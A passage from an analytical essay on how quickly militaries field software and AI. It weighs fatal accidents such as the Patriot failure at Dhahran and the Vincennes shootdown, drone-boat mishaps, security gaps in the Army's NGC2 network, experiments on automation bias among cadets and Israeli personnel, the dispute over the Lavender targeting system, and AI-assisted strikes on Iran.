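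People also tend to decide what was "fast" after they know the result. If German bombers had broken through in 1940, critics might now say that Britain had gambled its defence on third-rate equipment. If the Mark 14 had worked, the Navy's refusal to use up expensive torpedoes in tests might look like sensible thrift. A fairer comparison would choose the measure in advance, such as the number of months between the first prototype and use by ordinary units, or the number of realistic trials in between.

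Even with perfect measures, five cases are too few to estimate how much risk a given increase in speed adds, or how often good institutions make up for it. A force can move fast or slowly and learn well or badly, which makes four combinations and leaves little more than one case for each. The wars also differed in opponents, industry and luck. The cases can still refute rules that allow no exceptions, such as "the first to move wins" or "slow development is safe".

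Ships also differ from software in how easily mistakes can be corrected. MacKay and colleagues observe that a navy could not undo the mistake of choosing the wrong battleship. An army can change a targeting program overnight, so an early error may do less harm. But several of the worst faults in these cases were quick to correct. Gun crews could have closed the doors and put away the spare cordite in an afternoon, and the Pearl Harbor workshops needed only weeks to make the new torpedo part. Most of the 22 months went on persuading people that the torpedo was faulty. Better software tools will not shorten that kind of delay if nobody believes the first reports.

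## Whether haste or poor design caused past software accidents

Software has contributed to several fatal military accidents since the 1980s, and these are a closer precedent for AI than the histories of torpedoes or tanks. Investigators usually began by blaming the crews. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding argues that much of the harm started years earlier, when officials and contractors decided what the software would do without asking the people who would use it.

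### Building software in fixed stages

For decades, American defence contractors mostly built software by the "waterfall" method, in which work moves one way through fixed stages. Officials write the requirements, engineers design a system to meet them, programmers write the code, testers check it, and units receive it. Operators have little say until testing, when most of the money has been spent and changing the basic design would be slow and expensive. By then, most of the choices that matter for safety have also been made. Ding cites a study of military aviation which found that 70 to 90 per cent of these choices were made while engineers were still working out the concept.

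The main alternative is iterative development. Programmers give users an early version, watch what goes wrong, change it and repeat.

Ding thinks the waterfall method leads to accidents in three ways. It produces confusing interfaces, because engineers who have never used a system in combat decide what its screens show. It leaves developers unaware of how crews will use the system. And operators find faults only after they have become expensive to fix. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who tested an early control panel for the Patriot air defence system, told Ding that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already paid for it.

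The Patriot also provides the clearest example of an unforeseen use. On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery defending the area never fired at it. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second but stored one-tenth as a binary number cut off after 24 digits, which made every count too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours without a restart, the computer had made 3.6 million counts and its clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched the wrong place for the missile.

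Technical specialists already knew about the timing error and had written a patch. They gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Faster delivery would have saved those soldiers, but so would telling the crews to restart the computer every few hours, which would have kept the error small.

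### Aegis and the Iranian airliner

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was pursuing Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when its radar picked up Iran Air Flight 655. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and, about four minutes after it appeared, fired two missiles that killed all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might.

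Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He had served on ships with similar systems in the Vietnam War, and he recalled "literally screaming" at his boss about it in the 1970s. RCA left the indicator out, so operators in the middle of a battle had to work out the change themselves from altitudes at two different moments. According to Jaffe, the Navy and RCA discussed the company's written requirements in one meeting of a few hours. His managers had some reasonable objections: the display was short of space, more numbers might have overloaded the crew, and the shape of the radar beam could have made the indicator unreliable.

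A different explanation for the crew's mistake involves track numbers, the labels Aegis gives to radar contacts. A second American ship, the *Sides*, was following the airliner under another number. Aegis may have automatically switched the airliner to that number and given its old one to an American aircraft about to land on a carrier. Anyone on the *Vincennes* who asked about the old number would then have received the altitude of an aircraft that really was descending. Some analysts call this a freak occurrence, which would make the shootdown a good example of Perrow's normal accidents. Ding disagrees, because engineers could have foreseen the confusion and made Aegis alert the crew whenever it changed a number.

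The official investigation concentrated on the crew. Its 153-page report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. Government auditors, who had finished their interviews before the shootdown, had already found that the Navy's trials of Aegis were unrealistic because the mock attacks came from a predictable area and crews could often tell when one was about to start.

### Patriot in 2003 and the *McCain* in 2017

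Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents early in the Iraq War of 2003. One shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. Another locked its radar onto an American F-16, whose pilot responded by destroying the radar with a missile. A third shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. These three incidents made up a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in that war.

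The Army had known about some of the causes. The equipment for telling friend from foe had performed badly in training. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars, but the Army neither fixed this nor taught crews about it. A Pentagon advisory panel wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" by the lack of a robust fix. Ding attributes this to how Raytheon, the contractor, upgraded the software from 1985 onwards, with operators evaluating the system only when it was almost complete. He accepts that the F/A-18 case fits normal accident theory better, because several Patriot radars following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks, which developers would have struggled to predict.

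In August 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The captain had put the ship's navigation software into backup mode, which let crew members at different stations take over the steering. The crew then lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The ship had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, so nobody could tell by touch how the throttles were set. US transport safety investigators concluded that the design had made the crew's errors more likely.

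The Navy had not consulted its own experts on designing equipment for human use. After the collision, it surveyed crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In 2019 it announced that it would add physical throttles. Ding sees no sign that users will take part in the redesign, though the throttles seem to be a response to the crews' preference.

Fatigue and poor training also contributed to the collision. But the *McCain* case is evidence against the idea that skilled crews can simply work around bad software. The captain habitually used backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of the automatic functions, and that mode removed safeguards.

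### Slow programmes that still cut corners

Nobody rushed the basic software in these three cases. RCA won the Aegis contract 19 years before the *Vincennes* shootdown. Raytheon began work on modernising Patriot 18 years before the deaths in Iraq, and Northrop Grumman received its contract for the navigation system nine years before the collision. These cases therefore give advocates of faster adoption a good argument against treating a long development process as a safety measure.

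A slow programme can still be hasty about testing. In 1983 auditors reported that the Army had thought it necessary to go ahead with Patriot production even though tests had found major problems. People who have spent ten years and a lot of money on a system may be more reluctant to stop than people who recently started one.

Ding uses the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021 to show that iterative development does better. The US military flew out more than 120,000 people in 17 days, and its planners assigned landing and take-off slots with software from Kessel Run, the US Air Force's software unit. The number of flights eventually reached 2,627, far more than the software could handle, and the software started having trouble loading. Within 12 hours, Kessel Run's engineers had made several fixes, trying out repairs on a separate copy while liaison officers told them what the planners needed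 most. Kessel Run had developed the software in repeated cycles with its users, whereas the project it replaced, which Lockheed Martin won in 2006, still had little contact with users a decade later.

This is encouraging, but Ding acknowledges that it is only one mission. The planners could also see at once that the program was not loading, while the sailors on the *Vincennes* had no warning that they had an altitude wrong. A mistake in Kabul might have left an aircraft without a refuelling tanker and forced it to land in the wrong country, which is much less serious than shooting one down. Ding himself doubts that continuous updates would suit nuclear command and control.

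His choice of cases also limits what they can prove. The waterfall method was standard for military software, so most accidents would involve it even if it were harmless. If contractors used it for 95 per cent of systems, three accidents picked at random would all involve it 86 per cent of the time. The details of the accidents are better evidence than the number that involved the method. Jaffe asked for the missing indicator more than ten years before the shootdown, and testers reported before the war that Patriot confused aircraft with missiles. In both cases somebody knew about a specific weakness but had no effective way to get it fixed.

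Ding's argument supports speed when operators help shape a system from the start and can get it changed quickly. The Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models guarantees only their delivery. If a finished model arrives every few months from a company whose engineers have never met the unit using it, the process partly resembles the waterfall method. To get the benefits Ding describes, the unit would also need a way to report faults to someone who can fix them, either in the model or in the military software around it.

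### Crews who trusted too much or too little

Some researchers put more weight on how armed services use their software than on how contractors build it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET paper, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. The systems have similar capabilities, including identifying a radar contact, recommending an attack for a person to approve, and firing automatically unless someone intervenes. But the Army and Navy adopted very different habits in using them.

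| | Army with Patriot | Navy with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Guidance from 2002 makes automatic engagement the default | Several sailors help to identify a contact, even when the system could do so alone |
| Training | Critics found too many rote drills and too little practice in judgement | A 1991 manual warns that equipment for telling friend from foe may malfunction |
| Main accident | Crews accepted false identifications in 2003 | A crew acted against correct data in 1988 |

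In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a mode that required a person to approve the shot, and someone approved it. Crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, partly because the Army regarded it as a success in the Gulf War. The Navy taught its crews to rely on their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues treat the *Vincennes* as a case of bias against automation. In their account, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, and the crew did not accept that information.

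Kahn and colleagues are right that the crew rejected the machine's output if they saw the correct altitude but discounted it because they expected an attack. If the crew instead misread a crowded display, they made a mistake about the output without distrusting it. And if Aegis had given the airliner's old number to another aircraft, some of the crew believed the system's output. Elsewhere in the paper, Kahn and colleagues write more cautiously that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". Later studies that cite information overload and awkward displays as causes support Ding's explanation more than theirs.

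The comparison still shows that a service can make a system more or less dangerous without changing the software. It also weakens any claim that better development would have prevented all these accidents. An altitude indicator on the *Vincennes* would not have changed the captain's decision to chase gunboats, which put his crew under pressure. Ding replies that training has limits too. A Patriot crew with about a minute to decide and unreliable information about who was friendly could not have done much better with more practice.

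### Drone boats on a deadline

All the fatal cases involve software from slow programmes, so they cannot show how software from fast ones fails. The US Navy's drone boats provide some evidence. On 23 June 2025, in a California harbour, a support boat was towing a 16-foot drone boat out to sea for a test when the drone's engine started. The drone sped past, still attached by the tow rope, and capsized the support boat. The support boat's captain fell into the water and had no way to stop the drone, which turned back towards him. Another towboat moved between him and the drone, and a third boat picked him up. He declined medical attention.

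The most detailed explanation comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). Someone on the dock accidentally sent a command that released a safety lock. The drone went into autonomous mode, in which its software required it to stay 80 metres away from everything else, including the boat towing it. The test was part of the Replicator programme, whose deadline was less than two months away.

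In a shorter first explanation, a Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received "an inadvertent command", and that the Navy had paused the activity and was adding safety procedures (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). L3Harris, which supplied the autonomy software, said the person who sent the command did not work for the company.

A few weeks later, during another test, a drone boat stopped unexpectedly. While Navy staff were looking for the software problem, a second drone boat ran into it and rode over its bow, according to The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone-on-drone boat collision off California*. An anonymous source told Reuters, in a story carried by Dawn, that both accidents came from a mix of human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside suppliers'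 autonomy software. The Navy and the two boat builders declined to comment. Marine Link reported that the Pentagon had suspended a contract with L3Harris and that the admiral who ran the Navy's drone boat office had lost his job.

The June accident was partly a failure of interface design, much like the failures in Ding's slow programmes. One mistaken command could release the lock, and the people nearby could not easily see which mode the boat was in. After the accident, the boats soon had a physical button to block accidental commands and a clear display of the current mode, and rival companies agreed to share safety lessons. By contrast, Jaffe's indicator was still missing when the *Vincennes* went to the Gulf.

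It is uncertain how far the deadline was to blame. Manson describes growing pressure, but the safety investigation identified a mistaken command. In the Reuters story, excerpted in Station HYPO's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine officer and defence analyst, suggested that the trouble came from suddenly asking a slow organisation to move fast. If he is right, the same deadline might do less harm in an organisation that had practised working at that pace.

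### The Army's new command network

The link between haste and weakness is more explicit in Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the US Army's new battlefield network. It is meant to give soldiers and commanders one shared picture of a battle and a common place to run AI tools. The defence company Anduril, with partners including Palantir and Microsoft, won a $100 million contract for a prototype in July 2025. Anduril said a version was working in a field test eight weeks later.

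BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports that Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, called it "very high risk" in an internal memo on 5 September. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance, and the system did not record what they did. The Army had not checked the security of some outside companies' applications. One had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three others each had more than 200 weaknesses that still needed assessment. An enemy who got into the system might have stayed unnoticed.

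In the memo, Chiulli attributed the problems to what seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", as Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. This is stronger evidence that haste was to blame than anything in the drone boat cases, because it comes from an official who had examined the system.

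The companies and the Army played down the findings. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had dealt with the problems in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said streamlined security checks had let the Army find the weaknesses quickly and put protections in place (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). Garciga has a point, because the Army found the faults in a prototype, about two months after awarding the contract and before any unit had used it in combat.

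Security appears to have improved since then. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that specialists now scan each application before it enters the network and keep scanning it afterwards. In a recent test, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and isolated it automatically. Most of this evidence comes from Army officials, who have an interest in the programme's success.

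Soldiers have also had the kind of influence that Ding recommends. An early version of the tablet software made them repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders complained, and the suppliers redesigned it so that soldiers log in once. *Army Modernization* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the Army was collecting users' opinions at frequent tests, held monthly for much of the past year, and changing its requirements in response.

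But soldiers were unlikely to report the faults in Chiulli's memo. A clumsy login annoys every user, but someone who can open too many files may never notice, or may find it convenient. Finding such weaknesses takes security specialists who are independent enough to report bad news about the programme. Ding's remedy works best against awkward displays and unexpected uses, and a military that updates its software every month would still need people whose job is to attack the software.

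In July 2026, about 10,000 soldiers tested the network in the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reported overheating equipment, fairly frequent connection problems and applications that did not show all the data soldiers needed. Soldiers cooled some antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water, and some kept maps on whiteboards as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. The Army nevertheless declared the system ready for more units. Its secretary, Dan Driscoll, argued in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) that the biggest risk to national defence was moving too slowly.

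Expansion is under way. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* that the next major step was I Corps, whose units may be thousands of miles apart in the Pacific with unreliable communications. A corps based in Texas had already begun replacing its older network. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO found that the Army had no detailed schedule and no estimate of the total cost.

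Officials expect these units to adopt the system faster than the two divisions that spent about a year testing it. That expectation is reasonable for faults the test divisions have already found, but a corps spread across an ocean will use the network in ways that a division in the desert did not. At Dhahran, an unexpected use of the Patriot turned a small, known error into a fatal one.

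## Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

The American and Israeli armed forces both require a person to approve targets that AI helps to find. That person is often the last protection against faults that developers and testers missed. A military can field imperfect software early and do little harm if reviewers reliably catch its mistakes, but if they approve almost everything, officers will authorize attacks based on those mistakes.

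### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias leads analysts to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) and to fail to act because the machine gave no prompt (errors of omission). For example, an analyst might approve a strike on a lorry that the software has labelled a missile launcher, although the drone footage shows furniture in the back. An analyst might also overlook a launcher in plain view because the software had not drawn a yellow box around it.

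*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early experiment on errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect automated advice. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Three-quarters did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Experience does not guarantee protection. A later study found that experienced pilots made more errors of omission, in which people miss problems the automation does not flag, than inexperienced ones.

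Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias "weak" when a pilot follows the machine's advice without looking at the instruments, and "strong" when the pilot sees that the instruments contradict the advice and follows it anyway. The first pilot needs time and a habit of checking, while the second needs a better idea of how often the machine is wrong.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a machine's advice when they should follow it. They often do this after seeing a program make a mistake, even if it still outperforms them. In one account of the *Vincennes* shootdown, the crew disregarded correct data in this way. Aversion is hard to notice in war because when people wrongly reject a machine's advice to attack a launcher, there is no wreckage to investigate.

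### Why better software can make people less watchful

People seem to check a machine less carefully when it is nearly always right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that checking stops feeling worthwhile. An analyst who reviews 100 targets a day has about ten mistakes to catch each day if the software is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but only about one every ten days if it is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time.

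More accurate software can lead to fewer uncaught mistakes even when its reviewers are less watchful, as long as conditions stay the same. Suppose one program is wrong on 10 per cent of the targets it proposes, and its watchful reviewers miss a fifth of those mistakes. Uncaught mistakes then make up 2 per cent of all proposed targets. If a better program is wrong on 1 per cent of targets, but its reviewers have relaxed and miss four-fifths of the mistakes, the share is 0.8 per cent.

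Now suppose the enemy introduces a decoy that makes both programs wrong 30 per cent of the time. The watchful reviewers let through mistakes equal to 6 per cent of all proposals, and the relaxed ones let through 24 per cent. The program that performed better before the decoy is now the more dangerous one, and no one could have predicted this from its record. Critics of fast fielding describe this kind of fragility, although here the software's earlier success causes it.

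According to research that Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, automation bias also tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of helping with analysis. A ranked list of weapons therefore needs more careful checking than a map that combines sensor data, and Maven provides both.

### People who know a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how much 9,000 adults relied on AI in a simple military task. They surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then completed ten rounds, most of which had three steps:

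1. The participant had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.
2. An adviser gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing.
3. The participant kept the original answer or changed it.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. They explain this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

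The curve shows reliance more clearly than over-reliance because it counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right. The estimate for experts is also uncertain because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

The result is still relevant to the pace of adoption. GenAI.mil has quickly given a very large number of people some experience with AI, but few of them had signed up for training by June 2026. If soldiers resemble the public, such a rollout could make many of them less wary of AI and bring them to the level of knowledge at which people rely on it most.

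### Cadets compared with civilians

There is some evidence that future officers do better than the public. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide.

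| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change answer after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice, when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are low partly because the advice was correct in about half of these rounds, where following it did no harm. The bottom row covers only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusts for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and skill at the task.

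Kahn and colleagues treat the third row as a measure of algorithm aversion, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. But the count seems to include people whose first answer was already right, who had no reason to change it. Each cadet completed five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, so there were roughly 520 easier rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it can't have excluded many in which the cadet and the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The aversion figures of 44 and 45 per cent are therefore weak evidence of how often people reject good advice that contradicts them.

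The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and lessons about AI helped, but accept that they cannot prove it. Cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft, while civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The gap in automation bias remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this. However, knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who made errors, which counts against the idea that AI lessons made the difference. The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier, and many lived outside the United States.

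Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the AI adviser as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in testing. The civilians in the comparison hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. The cadets' habit is good, but it helps only if someone has tested the system and reports the results honestly, which a military cannot do if it fields a model before testing it.

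Ordinary soldiers may not do as well as the cadets. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came closer to the real decision of whether to kill someone than a survey that asks people to name an aircraft. It used a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and tested the replica's effect on the choices of 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The abstract, reproduced in full in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

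Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. Giving them more detail eliminated the gap. According to a reader who summarised the paper on Schneier's blog, the second experiment gave participants three pieces of source data for each strike. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study.

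These results weaken the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. They also fit older research that found people become more reluctant to rely on machines as the stakes rise. But people can be less willing to approve a machine's targets without being better at spotting the wrong ones. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and wary reviewers reject 200 without being able to tell which are wrong. On average, they will reject about 180 correct targets and 20 wrong ones. About 80 of the remaining 800 targets will be wrong, which is still 10 per cent.

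For the same reason, an explanation could help a reviewer see that the only evidence against a man is a phone he bought second-hand, or it could merely make a wrong target more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. A useful further experiment would count how many wrong targets reviewers reject with and without the explanation.

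### How many wrong targets would get through

The estimates from the aircraft task give a rough idea of how much reviewers might matter. Suppose again that software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong.

| Reviewers | Rate of following wrong advice | Wrong targets approved | Wrong targets approved, adding reviewers' own first mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the cadets | 8.3% | 8 | 31 |
| Like the civilians | 18.2% | 18 | 66 |
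| Approve everything | 100% | 100 | 100 |

The software leads reviewers to abandon a correct judgement and let through about 8 wrong targets if they are like the cadets (roughly 4 to 12, allowing for sample size), and about 18 if they are like the civilians (roughly 15 to 21).

Those numbers leave out reviewers who misjudge a target before they see the software's advice and then find that it agrees with them. The last column adds these mistakes, assuming that reviewers' first answers are wrong as often as participants' were in practice (23 per cent of the time for cadets and 48 per cent for civilians) and that nobody changes an answer when the software agrees. On these assumptions, most of the wrong targets get through because the reviewer lacked skill, and the rest because of automation bias. Teaching analysts to recognise targets could then prevent more mistakes than teaching them about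 AI.

The example is only illustrative, mainly because participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. Answering first makes people look at the evidence and gives them a judgement to defend. In a hurried targeting cell, the software's label may appear before the analyst has formed an opinion, so the analyst may follow it far more often.

The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time. If people relax when a machine is usually right, participants who spent a few minutes with this one were probably more alert than an analyst who has worked with a good system for months. But real analysts have more sources, more training and sometimes more time. A targeting staff could measure its own rate, instead of relying on rates from other settings, by slipping known false targets into the queue during exercises and counting how many its reviewers approve.

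### The dispute over Lavender

Some reports from Gaza describe reviewers who approved nearly everything. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972, described an AI system that the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants, and said the system had flagged about 37,000 people. The investigation relied on unnamed sources, whose accounts +972 also shared with the *Guardian*, according to Fortune (2024).

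An investigation quoted by Longreads (2024) reported that, early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check the underlying intelligence thoroughly. One source recalled spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The investigation put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent. If that rate is right and the system flagged about 37,000 people, it flagged about 3,700 of them wrongly.

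The Israel Defense Forces denied this in a written reply to the *Guardian*, saying it had no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

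A December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation contradicts parts of both accounts. Three people familiar with Lavender told the *Post* that it scored how likely each person was to belong to a militant group, which is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or frequently changing phone numbers, could raise the score. But the *Post* also reported that checking a target recommended by Lavender or another system took between three minutes and five hours, much longer than 20 seconds.

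The *Post* also found that the checks became weaker. Analysts had needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but the military reduced this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that at times the only check was that the target was male.

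A range of three minutes to five hours per name means little unless we know how often checks were short or long. About 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. If each had spent twelve hours a day only on checking, they could have reviewed 37,000 names in about half a day at three minutes per name, or in 51 days at five hours per name.

Kahn and colleagues cite the *Post* when they write that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". That goes further than the *Post* did, since checking that someone is male need not take longer than 20 seconds. Their claim that Lavender's use reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike is better supported. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes a similar point about the threshold. Software can report a level of certainty, but the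 military decides what level is enough, and a low threshold produces more targets and more mistakes.

The evidence supports the claim that the Israeli military relaxed its checks and that some soldiers skipped them. It doesn't establish how common the shortest checks were or how many people died because of them.

### Bias and orders

An analyst who has 20 seconds and is allowed to skip the evidence may approve a wrong target even without a bias towards trusting machines. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if Lavender's operators had no reasonable time to verify its output, wrongful use of the system caused the resulting deaths, not automation bias. Kahn and colleagues similarly warn that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case the fault lies with senior officers, and training the analysts will not correct it.

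One person told the *Post* that "in the beginning of the war, they cut the work in half", and accepted this as a necessity of war. "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work." No experiment on individual judgement can detect a decision like that. An exercise could help separate the two causes by giving the same analysts one minute per target, then ten minutes per target on a similar set. If they catch many more mistakes with ten minutes, the main problem is the schedule. If they still approve most of the wrong targets, they need better training, better evidence or different software.

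Hiding where a recommendation came from can also remove the check. The personnel in *Black Box Warfare* could be wary of AI because they knew they were dealing with it. In the real Israeli system, an analyst could open a prediction and see the information behind it, but senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. One former official doubted that even the people preparing the reports always knew.

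Some researchers think militaries expect too much of this last human check. A Modern War Institute article on AI accountability argues that overriding a system at the last moment is the least reliable way to fix its errors, because people have little time and incomplete information. Kahn (2025) writes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. During catapult launches from aircraft carriers, for example, the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer is more reliable at that moment.

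Pilots can trust that computer because the Navy has launched the same aircraft in much the same way many times and can see at once when a launch goes wrong. A targeting program faces an enemy who tries to deceive it, and no one may ever discover its mistakes. These differences make even a poor human check harder to give up. More broadly, Kahn recommends putting more effort into testing, training and procedures before anyone has to make a decision in seconds.

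Militaries could also slow reviewers down on purpose. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend what they call "epistemic friction", meaning software features that make people reflect before they accept its advice. A simple version would be to ask analysts for their own judgement before showing them the software's answer, as the aircraft experiments did. The delay need not be long. An extra minute on each of 1,000 targets adds about 17 hours of work, which 20 officers could finish in under an hour.

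Catching mistakes is only part of reviewing targets. The laws of war do not require armies to attack lawful targets, and commanders often leave some alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they lack the capacity to attack them all. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that AI weakens this restraint by supplying lawful targets much faster. Their argument is theoretical, and they have not tested it. Shereshevsky also asks whether armies fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software. If the two scholars are right about restraint, an army could cause far more destruction than before even if its reviewers caught every mistake.

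## What AI has delivered in recent wars

Accounts of AI in recent wars often mix up three measures. Output is the number of targets a force proposes or strikes. Accuracy is the share of those targets that the force has identified correctly. Effect is the difference the strikes make to the war. Governments publish a good deal about output but very little about accuracy, and people still disagree about effect.

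### The pace of strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which Kane and Chaudhry put at more than twice the opening pace of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 13,000 targets struck by 6 April. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven helped to identify the most important targets and choose weapons.

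The first day's total is weaker evidence for AI than it looks, because planners could prepare for it long in advance. The United States has compiled a list of Iranian targets over decades, and military lawyers review it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on the list.

The number of targets that appeared during the fighting is a better indication of what AI added. General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer, said more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were of this kind, according to the Indian news site LatestLY. That is about 31 per cent, or roughly 105 a day. Staff had to deal with each one before it moved, so Maven should help most with these targets.

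The number of strikes also depended on much besides software. The Maven programme's stated capacity is 5,000 targets a day, but US forces struck an average of about 340, or 7 per cent of that. Something else must have set the limit, such as aircraft, munitions or the supply of targets worth hitting. Chomsky's *Operation Epic Fury* cites White House figures of more than 10,200 air sorties, or about 270 a day. Central Command's equipment list includes three types of heavy bomber, nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and three types of refuelling plane.

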